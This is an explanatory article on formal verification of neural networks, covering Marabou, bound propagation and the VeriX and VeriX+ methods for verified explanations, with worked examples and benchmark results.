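# Formal explanations and certified robustness to distribution shift at the Stanford Center for Automated Reasoning

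## What a neural network verifier proves

Neural network verification is a branch of computer science that uses automated reasoning to prove statements about neural networks. A typical statement is that a network gives the same answer on every input in some set. Testing cannot establish this, because the set usually contains infinitely many inputs. A program that attempts the proof is called a *verifier*.

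Clark Barrett, who leads the Stanford Center for Automated Reasoning (Centaur), has worked on neural network verifiers since at least 2017. People mostly use these verifiers to check whether small changes to an input can change a network's prediction. Barrett and his coauthors have also used them to find which features of an input, such as the pixels of an image, are enough to determine the prediction, and to prove that an image classifier's prediction stays the same under fog, shear and other changes that a second neural network has learned from data.

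*Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (Wu, Tagomori and colleagues, June 2022) covers the learned changes. Its team came from Stanford, the University of Pennsylvania, Carnegie Mellon and the Japanese firm NRI Secure. *VERIX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022), published at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2023, covers the features. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), published at the AAAI conference in January 2026, introduced its successor, VeriX+, which made the explanations smaller and faster to compute. Min Wu, a postdoctoral scholar who works with Barrett, is first author of both VeriX papers. Haoze Wu, first author of the June 2022 paper, has since moved to Amherst College and VMware Research.

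### Specifications and counterexamples

A verifier needs a *specification*, which is the property to prove, in the form "if the input lies in this set, the output satisfies this condition". Specifications can be hard to write. As Albarghouthi (2021) points out in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, nobody has a formula for what it means to recognise a cat, so verification is limited to narrower properties that do have a formula. One of the textbook's examples comes from a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The network scores each possible manoeuvre, and the aircraft takes the one with the lowest score. The specification is that if the other aircraft is slow and at least 55,947 feet away, and the unmanned aircraft is fast, then the score for doing nothing stays below 1,500. Writing this specification required knowledge of collision avoidance.

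Robustness is the property that researchers study most, partly because it needs no such expertise. It starts from one input and a *perturbation set*, the set of altered versions of that input over which the output must not change. Usually the perturbation set is a *norm ball*, which contains all inputs within a fixed distance, written ε, of the original. As a formula, the specification is

$$\|x - \bar{x}\|_p \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; C(x) = \bar{y}$$

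where x̄ is the original input, ȳ is its label and C(x) is the class that the network assigns to the altered input x. The letter p selects a way of measuring distance. With p = ∞, the distance between two inputs is the largest change in any single feature, so every feature may move by up to ε regardless of what the others do. If the pixels of an image run from 0 for black to 1 for white, an ε of 0.1 lets every pixel get a tenth lighter or darker, all at once and in any pattern.

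An input in the perturbation set that violates the specification is a *counterexample*. For robustness, this is an input within ε of the original that the network labels differently.

### A classifier with three features

A classifier with three features, a, b and c, might answer "yes" when its score, 4a + 2b + c − 4.8, is above 0. On the input (1, 1, 1), the score is 2.2, so the answer is "yes".

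If each feature can move by up to 0.3, the score drops most when all three go down by 0.3, because all three weights are positive. The score then drops by 0.3 × (4 + 2 + 1) = 2.1, which leaves 0.1. Since this is still above 0, the calculation proves that the answer is "yes" at every point of the cube that runs from 0.7 to 1.3 in each direction.

If every feature can instead move by up to 0.5, the score can drop by 3.5, to −1.3, and the point (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) is a counterexample. Anyone can confirm this by putting the three numbers into the formula. The border between the two outcomes is 2.2 ÷ 7, a little over 0.314.

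Just past that border, random testing rarely finds a counterexample. At an ε of 0.32, the specification is false because the corner (0.68, 0.68, 0.68) scores −0.04. But the counterexamples fill only a very small region at that corner, so random draws from the cube would find one about once in 197,000 tries.

The verdict also depends on the distance measure, which determines the set of inputs the proof covers. If the *total* movement across the three features may not exceed 0.5 (p = 1), the most damaging change is to move a by the full 0.5 and leave the other two features alone. The score then drops by only 2.0, and the answer "yes" holds at the same ε at which it failed before.

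### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is *sound* if it never reports a false property as proved. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it proves every true property. A verifier could be sound without being complete by answering "unknown" to everything, or complete without being sound by answering "proved" to everything.

The field cares far more about soundness. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes rules under which a correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, a timeout or an "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. One entrant, SobolBox, samples inputs, adjusts the most promising ones to make the outputs more extreme, and reports that a property holds if the range of outputs it has found contains no violation. Its developer describes those answers as "high-confidence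 but unsound", which also fairly describes testing in general.

A complete verifier is guaranteed to prove or disprove a property only if it has enough time. The competition caps the total time for a set of related problems at six hours, an average of 3.6 minutes each for a set of 100. A complete verifier that runs out of time returns "unknown", as any other verifier would.

Rounding also limits soundness. Many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, but the computer that runs the network rounds at every step. Very close to the boundary between two answers, the mathematical network and the running program can disagree. Ladner and colleagues tightened the competition's checking of counterexamples in 2026 for this reason, but concede that no rule settles the borderline cases independently of the software that runs the network. Most of these proofs are therefore about the function that the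 network's weights define, and they apply to the deployed program only up to rounding.

### Why real networks are harder

The three-feature classifier is easy to verify because its score is a single weighted sum, so the signs of the weights determine the worst corner of the cube. A neural network stacks layers of weighted sums and passes the results through an *activation function*. A common one, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, computes max(0, x), which leaves a positive number alone and turns a negative one into 0. A network of ReLUs is *piecewise linear*, meaning that its inputs fall into regions and the whole network behaves like a weighted sum within each region.

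A network can have a great many regions, because each ReLU is either active or inactive and n of them allow up to 2ⁿ combinations. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed that checking even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The collision-avoidance networks they worked on have only 300 ReLUs each, which is small for a neural network but already allows about 10⁹⁰ combinations.

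Verifiers deal with this in two ways, which a toy network can illustrate. The network has one input x between −1 and 1, two ReLUs that compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and an output that adds them. The output equals the absolute value of x, so it never exceeds 1. The specification is that the output stays below 1.5.

Exhaustive search splits the problem into cases. If x is positive, the ReLU that computes max(0, −x) contributes nothing and the output is x, which is at most 1. If x is negative, the output is −x, which is also at most 1. Both cases satisfy the specification, so it holds. On a larger network, the verifier fixes one ReLU after another as active or inactive, solves the linear problem that remains, and backtracks when a choice leads to a contradiction. This method is sound and complete, but the number of cases can double with every ReLU.

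*Bound propagation* is fast because, instead of searching through the cases, it carries lower and upper limits through the network layer by layer. Since x lies between −1 and 1, each ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 1, so their sum lies between 0 and 2. The upper limit is above 1.5, so the method returns "unknown" even though the specification is true. An output of 2 would require x to be 1 and −1 at once, but the method cannot rule this out because it computes the limits for each ReLU separately. The method is sound because its limits always enclose the true range, but it is incomplete because they can be too wide.

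Better versions use straight lines in x, rather than fixed numbers, as limits. In the toy network, (x + 1)/2 is never below max(0, x), and (1 − x)/2 is never below max(0, −x). The two lines add up to 1, which proves the specification without a case split. CROWN and DeepPoly, two methods that appear throughout the Centaur papers, use this approach. In a deep network, the gaps between the lines and the ReLUs accumulate from layer to layer, so the limits move further apart again.

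Most current tools combine the two approaches. They propagate bounds, split a case where the bounds are too loose, and propagate again. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, does this on graphics processors. Bound propagation alone is still fairly effective. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entrant that looks for a counterexample and then propagates bounds without splitting, came ninth of thirteen. Some of the tools ranked below it do split cases, but they entered fewer benchmarks.

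### Marabou

The experiments in all three Centaur papers rely on Marabou, a verifier that Barrett and a large group of coauthors, many of them at Stanford and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, have developed over several years. It began as a new implementation of Reluplex, the algorithm from the 2017 paper. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes the version that followed.

To check a specification, Marabou takes the equations of the network and the condition on the input, adds the *opposite* of the condition on the output, and searches for numbers that satisfy all of them. For the three-feature classifier at an ε of 0.3, it would search for values of a, b and c between 0.7 and 1.3 that make the score 0 or less. Any such values would be a counterexample, and if none exist, the specification holds.

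The search alternates between the two approaches. Marabou first propagates bounds, by default with DeepPoly/CROWN, and replaces any ReLU whose input can have only one sign with a linear equation. It relaxes the remaining ReLU constraints, finds values that satisfy the relaxed version, and adjusts them to reduce their total violation of the original constraints. If the total reaches zero, the values are a counterexample. If it stays above zero, Marabou picks the ReLU with the largest estimated effect on the total, splits it into its active and inactive cases, and propagates bounds again in each. The procedure is sound and complete for piecewise-linear networks. Smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid require additional techniques, and handling them became the main technical problem in the work on learned changes.

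A verifier is a complicated program and may have bugs, so Marabou can also write out a certificate of its proof for a separate program to check. It produced certificates for 113 of 180 benchmark problems from the collision-avoidance system. The option does not work with some of Marabou's features, including parallel solving.

Marabou came second in the 2023 competition and first among the tools that run on ordinary processors. It was not among the thirteen entrants in 2026. *FAME* (2026), which presents a later method for computing explanations, faults existing methods for relying heavily on exact solvers such as Marabou, which do not scale to large networks and cannot use graphics processors. That criticism seems right, and the reliance on Marabou limits the size of network for which the Centaur results are practical. However, a different verifier could produce both the explanations and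 the proofs about learned changes, so the methods themselves do not impose this limit.

### What a robustness proof leaves out

A robustness check gives one result for the whole input. The three-feature classifier passes at 0.3 and fails at 0.5, with a counterexample in which a, b and c have all changed. The counterexample doesn't show whether the answer depends on a alone or on all three. This limitation is much more serious for an image of 784 pixels, the size of the handwritten digits in the standard MNIST collection. The check shows how far all the pixels can change before the prediction does, but not which pixels the prediction depends on. VeriX addresses this by running the verifier many times with different pixels held fixed.

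The ball is also a poor model of how images change outside the laboratory. Rotating a handwritten digit by a few degrees can turn pixels at the edge of a stroke from black to nearly white, a change of almost 1. A ball wide enough to include that change is useless, because even at an ε of 0.5, the ball around every image contains the same uniformly grey picture. No classifier could be robust at that radius on both a 3 and a 7. Proofs therefore have to use small balls, which exclude the rotated digit. Small balls also exclude fog, which shifts most pixels a long way in the same direction.

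Researchers have used Marabou to check robustness to brightness and uniform haze, which simple linear constraints on the pixels can describe. But, as Wu and colleagues observe, nobody has a simple expression for all the ways snow can fall across a street sign. The Marabou team made a similar point when it proposed a set of problems on learned changes for the competition. According to *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024), researchers more commonly study handcrafted perturbations, although real-world shifts are "of practical interests".

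Robustness to small perturbations also does not seem to bring robustness to natural distribution shift. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) found that techniques which help classifiers against synthetic perturbations gave little or no consistent improvement on shifts in real data. The study is six years old, and it measured accuracy rather than proving anything about individual inputs, but it is a reason to doubt that a proof for a small ball around an image reveals much about changes in weather. Albarghouthi, among others in the field, argues that specification is harder than verification. Fog is a good example, because a verifier can't start until someone has specified the set of foggy images.

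## VeriX: finding the features that fix a prediction

VeriX fixes some features of an input at their original values and lets the others change. If a verifier proves that these changes cannot alter the prediction, the fixed features are a *verified explanation* of the prediction, and the others are *irrelevant features*.

In symbols, let A be the set of fixed features and B the set of all the others. A is a verified explanation of the network's prediction on x̄ if every input x satisfies

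$$x_A = \bar{x}_A \;\text{ and }\; \|x_B - \bar{x}_B\|_p \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; C(x) = C(\bar{x})$$

This is the robustness specification with one extra condition, which fixes the features in A. If a network outputs a number, such as a distance, instead of a class, its output has to stay within a chosen margin of the original output, called the *output tolerance*.

The set of all features always satisfies the definition, because it leaves no feature free to change, so a useful explanation has to be small. An explanation is *minimal* if dropping any feature from it would break the guarantee, and *smallest* if no other explanation has fewer features. VeriX looks for minimal explanations. Wu and colleagues call these "optimal", but they are not necessarily the smallest.

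### Explanations before VeriX

The best-known explanation methods provide no formal guarantees. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*. LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around one input and presents it as the explanation. In *Anchors* (2018), they conceded that LIME doesn't indicate how faithful the simple model is or where it stops applying.

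Their replacement, Anchors, is closer to VeriX. An anchor is a rule that is probably enough to fix the prediction. For the review "This movie is not bad", the anchor is the pair of words "not" and "bad". The algorithm samples altered reviews that contain both words, and accepts the rule once it is confident that at least 95% of such reviews get the same prediction. Anchors works on any classifier it can run, without access to the weights. In a user study, it helped people predict what a model would do. But because the algorithm checks only a sample, it can miss reviews that contain both words and get a different prediction.

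Researchers were also computing explanations with proofs before VeriX. In *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018) required the prediction to hold for every possible value of the features outside the explanation. This guarantee is much stronger than VeriX's, but the explanation often has to include almost every feature. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) show why in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, using a classifier that answers "yes" if the first of three features lies between 0 and 2 and four times that feature is at least the sum of the other two. On the input (1, 1, 1) the answer is "yes". If features can take any value, changing any one of the three can change the answer, so the only explanation is all three. If the total change may not exceed 1, fixing the first feature is enough.

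La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues had already bounded the changes for text in *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (2021). A language model represents each word as a point in a high-dimensional space. Their method fixes some words of a review and lets each of the others move anywhere in a box around its k nearest neighbours. The box also contains points that correspond to no word, so the proof covers more than word substitutions. The user can give each word a weight, and an explanation is optimal if its words have the lowest total weight. If all the weights are equal, an optimal explanation is one with the fewest words.

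VeriX applies bounded changes to images. It drops the costs and finds only minimal explanations, since searching for a smallest one over hundreds of pixels usually takes too much computation.

### Freeing one feature at a time

VeriX starts with every feature fixed and goes through them in a *traversal order*. At each step it frees the next feature, along with those already found irrelevant, and runs the verifier.

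If the verifier proves that the prediction can't change, the new feature is irrelevant and stays free. If it finds a counterexample, VeriX adds the feature to the explanation and fixes it again permanently. VeriX also keeps the counterexample as a *counterfactual*, an input close to the original that the network classifies differently.

The three-feature classifier, whose score is 4a + 2b + c − 4.8, shows how much the order matters. On the input (1, 1, 1), the score is 2.2. With an ε of 0.5, freeing a can lower it by 2.0, b by 1.0 and c by 0.5. The answer stays "yes" as long as the lowest possible score is above 0.

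| Traversal order | Free features | Lowest score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| c, b, a | c | 1.7 | c is irrelevant |
| | c, b | 0.7 | b is irrelevant |
| | c, b, a | −1.3 | a joins the explanation |
| a, b, c | a | 0.2 | a is irrelevant |
| | a, b | −0.8 | b joins the explanation |
| | a, c | −0.3 | c joins the explanation |

The first order gives the explanation {a}, with the counterfactual (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The second gives {b, c}, with the counterfactuals (0.5, 0.5, 1) and (0.5, 1, 0.5). Both explanations are minimal, but only {a} is smallest.

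VeriX checks each feature once to find a minimal explanation. Ignatiev and colleagues point out that finding a smallest explanation takes, in the worst case, a number of checks that grows exponentially with the number of features.

### Choosing the order

A good order frees the least influential features first, because freeing each of them uses up little of the margin. In the example, b and c together lower the score by less than a does alone. For a single weighted sum, this rule always produces an explanation with the fewest possible features. In a network with several layers, the features interact, so the rule is only a heuristic.

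VeriX estimates each pixel's influence by drastically changing the pixels one at a time and recording how far the network's confidence in its prediction falls. For traffic signs, it sets the pixel to 0. Most of the background in MNIST images is already 0, so there it replaces the pixel's value x with 1 − x.

Wu and colleagues compared this order with 100 random ones on each of the first ten MNIST test images. The sensitivity-based order almost always gave a smaller explanation, often much smaller. The random orders also produced very different minimal explanations. Eight of the explanations for one "0" had no pixel common to all of them, as did six for one "priority road" sign.

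A theorem proved by Huang and Marques-Silva implies that a feature belongs to every minimal explanation exactly when changing that feature alone, within ε, can change the prediction. So on those two images, changing any single pixel within ε couldn't change the prediction. The same is true of changing any single feature in the three-feature classifier at 0.5, where {a} and {b, c} don't overlap.

The sensitivity estimate sets a pixel to 0 instead of moving it by up to ε, a weakness that Wu and colleagues concede in the VeriX+ paper. A dark pixel barely changes when VeriX deletes it, so its estimated sensitivity can be low even if the network weights it heavily. Independent tests in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026), which compared several orders on the same small networks, suggest that this matters. On 100 traffic-sign images, explanations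 averaged 737 features with VeriX's order and 357 with the VeriX+ order, which uses changes within ε. On MNIST the gap was smaller, 91 to 72. Dark pixels may be part of the reason, since reversing a pixel's value avoids that problem.

### What the guarantees require

If the verifier is sound, VeriX always returns a verified explanation. VeriX starts with an empty set of irrelevant features and adds a feature only after the verifier has proved the specification for the enlarged set. The last successful proof therefore covers all the irrelevant features together.

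The explanation is also minimal if the verifier is complete as well as sound, because every feature in it then has a counterexample. VeriX may free more features later, but that only enlarges the perturbation set, which still contains the old counterexample. VeriX therefore never has to recheck a feature it has fixed.

When the verifier times out, VeriX adds the feature to the explanation, just as it does when the verifier finds a counterexample. The guarantee still holds, because fixing an extra feature can't break it, but the explanation may no longer be minimal. When Wu and colleagues replaced Marabou's complete search with DeepPoly, which only propagates bounds, the average MNIST explanation grew from 180.6 to 330.8 of the 784 pixels. Loose bounds accounted for nearly half of the larger explanation.

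The problem gets much worse on bigger networks. De Palma and colleagues computed these explanations with a limit of 60 seconds per check. On a network with about 230,000 ReLUs, an MNIST explanation took four hours and contained 452 pixels on average, and the verifier had not found a counterexample for any of them. Such an explanation is still sound, because fixing those pixels, more than half of the image, is sufficient to fix the prediction. But every pixel was included because its check timed out, so the user doesn't learn whether any of them is needed.

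One suggestion is to list the undecided features separately and leave them free in later checks, which makes counterexamples easier to find. This method found counterexamples for 207 of 457 pixels on average. The guarantee still requires fixing both the undecided pixels and those with counterexamples, but the user can see which are which.

### Digits, traffic signs and taxiways

Wu and colleagues computed minimal explanations only for small networks. Their main MNIST classifier has two hidden layers of ten ReLUs each and an accuracy of 92.26%, which is low for MNIST. They say they wanted to know whether even a very simple model would yield sensible explanations. Their traffic-sign classifier, a convolutional network, distinguishes the ten most common classes in the German dataset GTSRB with 93.83% accuracy.

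Even at this size, VeriX is slow. With ε at 3%, one explanation took about 160 seconds on an MNIST network with 20 ReLUs, although a typical check took about a hundredth of a second. On convolutional networks, an MNIST image took 83 minutes and a traffic sign took 3.6 hours. Using only bound propagation, VeriX explained images on a traffic-sign network with more than 100,000 ReLUs in about two and a half hours each, but without guaranteeing that the explanations were minimal. LIME and Anchors are much faster because they only run the network on altered inputs. Wu and colleagues expect VeriX to scale as verifiers improve.

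The explanations look sensible on traffic signs. In the examples that Wu and colleagues published in January 2024, the pixels cluster on the contents of the sign, such as the arrow in "keep right", and mostly leave out the surroundings. On MNIST, the explanations include parts of the digit but also many scattered background pixels. Wu and colleagues explain that a prediction of "2" depends on certain background pixels not being white, because otherwise the digit could be a "0" or a "3".

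The proof doesn't establish that reading. At an ε of 5%, which the paper uses for MNIST in its comparison with Anchors, a black pixel can rise only from 0 to 0.05. No background pixel turns white, and the counterfactual still looks like a "2" to a person. Slightly changing a pixel in the explanation, along with the irrelevant pixels, can change the network's answer. The network may well use that pixel to rule out a "0", but the counterexample is equally consistent with the network being fragile.

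VeriX also works for regression. Wu and colleagues trained a network to estimate how far an aircraft is from the centreline of a taxiway, using small greyscale pictures from a camera on the right wing. Its average error was 0.824 metres. The explanations trace the centreline and a more distant line, and include an unmarked area at the bottom centre of the picture. Wu and colleagues argue that the network needs this area to detect where the centreline is absent. A regression explanation depends on the output tolerance as well as on ε, because a looser tolerance makes more pixels irrelevant. It can also be quicker to compute, because VeriX has only one output to bound at each step, whereas for a digit it has to rule out nine other labels. On the simplest networks, an explanation took 115 seconds for a taxiway picture and 161 for a digit, even though the taxiway picture has almost twice as many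 pixels.

### The comparison with Anchors

Wu and colleagues credit VeriX with 100% robustness on MNIST and GTSRB, and Anchors with less, but they tested the two methods differently. For Anchors, they kept the pixels in the anchor and superimposed other images on the rest. The network classified one "keep right" sign altered this way as a "yield" sign with 99.92% confidence. For VeriX, the 100% refers to changes within ε, which was 5% on MNIST and 0.5% on GTSRB. On a scale of 256 grey levels, 0.5% is about one level, which is too small a change to see.

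The 100% follows from the soundness theorem, so it isn't really an experimental result. It also doesn't measure how a VeriX explanation would fare if someone pasted another image behind it. The overlay test has some justification, because Ribeiro and colleagues used the same procedure to find anchors in images, although they called the resulting pictures "admittedly bizarre". But the test can't rank the two methods. A fairer comparison would fix the pixels of each anchor and have Marabou check whether changing the others within the same ε can change the prediction.

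La Malfa and colleagues did run a comparison of that kind on text. The anchors scored well on Anchors' own measure, with an average precision between 97% and 99.6%. But at most 12.5% were robust when the remaining words could move within the boxes, and none were for one combination of network and dataset. This is good evidence that sampling misses exceptions that a verifier finds, at least for small text classifiers. It also supports the basic complaint about Anchors better than the image experiment does.

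### How the explanation depends on ε

A verified explanation always depends on ε. For one MNIST "0", an ε of 1% gives an empty explanation because the network is robust on the whole ε-ball, so no pixel has to stay fixed. La Malfa and colleagues describe a ten-word review of a Lord of the Rings film where an ε of 0.1 gives an explanation containing the entire text. Neither result helps someone who wants to know which parts of the input matter.

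Between these extremes, changing ε can change which features are in the explanation as well as how many. The three-feature classifier has an empty explanation at ε = 0.3, and at 0.5 its minimal explanations are {a} and {b, c}. At 0.6, changing a alone can change the answer, so {b, c} is no longer sufficient and {a} is the only minimal explanation. At 1, the minimal explanations are {a, b} and {a, c}. The size of the smallest explanation never falls as ε grows, since any set that is sufficient for large changes is also sufficient for small ones. The number of minimal explanations can fall, as it does here between 0.5 and 0.6, so Huang and Marques-Silva appear to be mistaken in stating that it can't.

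Wu and colleagues defend the bound ε because unlimited changes can produce explanations too coarse to be useful. That seems right, but someone then has to choose ε, and no value is obviously correct. The choice partly determines which pixels appear to matter, so an explanation published without its ε is close to meaningless.

Most real-world changes fall outside any small norm ball, so the proof doesn't cover them. Putting a traffic sign in front of a different building, for example, changes the background pixels by much more than 0.5%. When VeriX labels the background irrelevant, the proof shows only that the network tolerates very slight changes to it, not that the network ignores it.

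### Sufficient features and the network's reasons

Even within ε, a sufficient set of features doesn't show how the network computes its answer. The explanation {b, c} is correct and minimal, but feature a counts as irrelevant even though it has the largest weight in the formula. "Irrelevant" means only that a can vary within ε without changing the answer while b and c stay fixed.

This matters for one of the uses that Wu and colleagues propose. They suggest that if a model that diagnoses skin conditions is biased, VeriX could expose the bias by including skin tone in the explanation. If changing skin tone alone can change the diagnosis, every explanation will include it. But if skin tone affects the diagnosis only in combination with other features, VeriX may leave it out, as it left out a, and users could wrongly conclude that the model is unbiased.

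A single check can determine whether skin tone alone can change the diagnosis, without computing a full explanation. The check lets the features that encode skin tone vary and keeps everything else fixed. La Malfa and colleagues call a decision biased if changing only protected features, such as these, can alter it. They prove that this happens exactly when every verified explanation includes at least one protected feature. Their search found film reviews for which every explanation had to include a proper name, such as that of the actor Salma Hayek.

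## VeriX+: smaller and faster explanations, and their uses

VeriX is slow because it runs one check per feature, and a poor traversal order can make its explanations much larger than necessary. VeriX+, by Wu and colleagues, uses a different traversal order that makes explanations smaller. It also tests features in batches and compares the predicted class with its most likely alternatives first, which both save time without changing the explanation. A variant of an older algorithm called QuickXplain can replace the batch method, and it affects both explanation size and running time.

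### Ordering features by bound propagation

VeriX+ ranks features by how changing each one by up to ε can affect the network's score for the predicted class, rather than by deleting or reversing pixels. For each feature, it fixes all the others and uses bound propagation to compute a lower bound on that score. It then sorts the features from the highest bound to the lowest. VeriX+ tries to free features with high bounds early because changing any one of them within ε can do little to lower the score.

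For the three-feature classifier at an ε of 0.5, the limits are 1.7 for c, 1.2 for b and 0.2 for a, so the order is c, b, a. This order gives the smallest explanation, {a}. Loose limits can produce a worse order and a larger explanation, but the explanation is still sound because the verifier has to prove that the freed features are irrelevant.

A prediction can change because the predicted class's score falls or because a rival's score rises far enough, so De Palma and colleagues rank features by a lower limit on the gap between the scores of the predicted class and its closest rival. This ranking is more logical, but it made little difference in their tests. On a network with 100 ReLUs, it cut the average explanation for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, from 223 pixels to 204. On MNIST, the VeriX+ order gave smaller explanations, with 77 pixels against 83 for the best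 version of the new ranking.

### Testing features in batches

VeriX+ uses a form of binary search. It splits the ordered list of features in half and checks whether it can free the whole first half at once. If the verifier proves that it can, VeriX+ checks the second half in the same way. If a check fails, it splits that half again, down to single features if necessary. With a complete verifier, this finds the same explanation as testing features one by one in the same order, because a proof that covers a batch also covers each feature in it.

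If only the last of 784 pixels belongs in the explanation, binary search finds it in 18 checks instead of 784. But if every feature belongs in the explanation, binary search is slower than one-by-one testing. With eight features, it takes 11 checks instead of 8, because it checks every feature individually and also checks three batches that fail (features 1 to 4, 1 to 2, and 5 to 6). For 784 pixels, the formula that Wu and colleagues derive gives a worst case of 1,295 checks.

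Binary search therefore works best when the explanation is small and the irrelevant features are next to each other in the order. This is why the new order makes explanations faster to compute as well as smaller. On a convolutional traffic-sign network, binary search took 394 seconds per image with the old order and 251 with the new one.

### Checking the likeliest rivals first

On a network with ten classes, each check consists of up to nine problems, one for each class that might score higher than the predicted one. VeriX went through them in no particular order. VeriX+ starts with the class with the second-highest score, because a counterexample is most likely to involve a class that scores close to the predicted one. The check can stop as soon as the verifier finds a counterexample. This order saves no time when the features are irrelevant, because the verifier then has to rule out all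 nine classes. It also doesn't apply to networks with a single output.

### The QuickXplain variant

Ulrich Junker published QuickXplain in 2004 for problems with too many constraints to satisfy at once. Like binary search, it splits the list of features in half and tries to free the first half. If that fails, it tries the second half before splitting the first further, so it can free later features before earlier ones.

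QuickXplain can find a smaller explanation even when the order is poor. Suppose the three-feature classifier's features are ordered a, b, c and ε is 0.5. Binary search keeps to the order and ends with {b, c}. QuickXplain fails to free a and b together, so it frees c. It then fails to free a alongside c, frees b instead, and ends with {a}. This takes five checks, while one-by-one testing takes three.

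QuickXplain helps little when the order is already good. On the convolutional traffic-sign network, switching from binary search to QuickXplain reduced the average explanation from 569.0 to 506.0 pixels with the old order. With the new order, it reduced the average only from 355.8 to 355.3 pixels and increased the time from 251 to 330 seconds. That reduction is too small to justify the extra time, so binary search looks like the better default.

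### Results

Wu and colleagues explained the first 100 test images from each of three collections, leaving out any image on which the network was robust to changing every pixel. They also tested two transformers, the type of network used in language models. One estimates an aircraft's distance from the centreline of a taxiway, and the other classifies film reviews as positive or negative. The table compares VeriX with VeriX+ using the new order and binary search. Sizes are in pixels, or in tokens (words and parts of words) for the reviews.

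| Network | VeriX size | VeriX+ size | VeriX seconds | VeriX+ seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 186.7 | 179.5 | 92.3 | 28.4 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 105.7 | 100.8 | 439.2 | 42.0 |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 529.4 | 333.6 | 614.9 | 149.7 |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 569.0 | 355.8 | 1,897.6 | 251.0 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 588.9 | 465.8 | 438.0 | 238.8 |
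| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 664.8 | 553.5 | 1,617.0 | 371.1 |
| Taxiway, transformer | 150.2 | 91.2 | 749.2 | 377.5 |
| Film reviews, transformer | 20.0 | 15.0 | 161.2 | 37.3 |

The time savings are substantial everywhere and reach a factor of ten on the convolutional MNIST network. The explanations shrank by more than a third on traffic signs but hardly at all on MNIST. In an earlier version of the paper, *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2024) speculate that VeriX's MNIST explanations were already close to the smallest possible. On CIFAR-10, the convolutional network's explanations still contain more than half of the 1,024 pixels.

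The traffic-sign sizes and times can't be compared directly with the earlier ones because the networks and the values of ε are different. The traffic-sign results use an ε of 1%, while the comparison between VeriX and Anchors used 0.5%.

The film-review result depends on how Wu and colleagues selected the reviews. They kept only reviews of more than 500 tokens, to focus on harder problems, and then excluded any whose explanation had 50 tokens or more, to focus on "meaningful explanations". The second filter guarantees an average below 50 tokens. An explanation of 15 tokens for such a long review is still impressive, but we can't tell from the average how often the method produces one. The proofs also let each token outside the explanation move by a Euclidean distance of only 0.05 in the space where the network represents words. A ball of that size may contain no other word, unlike the boxes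 that La Malfa and colleagues drew around each word's nearest neighbours.

VeriX+ also did better than two other formal methods. *Distance-Restricted Explanations* (Izza, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses VeriX's order with a different binary search, which restarts from the beginning of the list whenever it finds a feature that has to stay fixed. Across six image networks, this method needed between 2.6 and 7.5 times as many checks as VeriX+ with QuickXplain. On the convolutional traffic-sign network, its explanations averaged 479.2 pixels, compared with 275.1 for VeriX+. The VeriX+ average is lower here than in the table, presumably because the comparison covers a different selection of images.

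Huang and Marques-Silva had already adapted QuickXplain to explanations, but tested it on networks with only five features. When Wu and colleagues ran that version with the VeriX+ order, it produced explanations of the same size but needed 832.7 checks on the same traffic-sign network, compared with 559.3 for their own version. The older version needs more because it rechecks single features that have just failed a check. Two of the running times published for this comparison are identical to the explanation sizes and look like misprints, so the number of checks is the safer measure.

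### Explanation size as a warning sign

A prediction may deserve less trust if most of the image must stay fixed to keep the prediction from changing. Wu and colleagues tested whether explanation size can reveal images unlike those the network was trained on. They gave the convolutional MNIST network 300 handwritten digits, along with 300 CIFAR-10 photographs and 300 traffic signs, both cropped to the size of the digit images and converted to greyscale.

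They measured the result by AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen foreign image has a larger explanation than a randomly chosen digit. Guessing would give 50%. Explanation size reached 93% for CIFAR-10 and 98% for traffic signs, in both cases beating the standard baseline, which is the network's confidence in its prediction.

This is a very easy test. MNIST digits are white strokes on a black background, and a program that only measured how much of the picture is black could probably tell most of them from photographs. The experiment doesn't include the subtler shifts that a useful detector would have to notice, such as digits written with a different pen or signs photographed in fog. Part of the effect may come from pixel brightness rather than unfamiliarity. A black pixel can only get lighter, while a grey one can move by ε in both directions, so the perturbation set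 around a grey photograph is larger. Wu and colleagues say they wanted to illustrate a use of formal explanations, not to outperform the best detectors. Speed is another obstacle, because an explanation takes tens of seconds, while the confidence score is computed along with the prediction.

Explanation size is also somewhat informative about whether a prediction is correct. In the 2024 version, Wu and colleagues collected 500 correct and 500 incorrect predictions for each of two datasets, and trained a simple classifier to distinguish them using explanation size and confidence. It was right 82% of the time on MNIST and 73% on traffic signs, compared with 50% for guessing. They did not report the accuracy of a classifier that used confidence alone, so it is unclear how much explanation size added.

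*Adversarial training* has a clearer effect. This technique trains the network partly on images that an attack has altered slightly to fool it. Wu and colleagues attacked half of the training images in each round and compared the resulting MNIST network with an ordinary one. Accuracy fell slightly on normal images, from 93.76% to 92.85%, but rose from 23.66% to 82.66% on attacked images. The average explanation for correctly classified normal images shrank from 177.20 pixels to 128.22.

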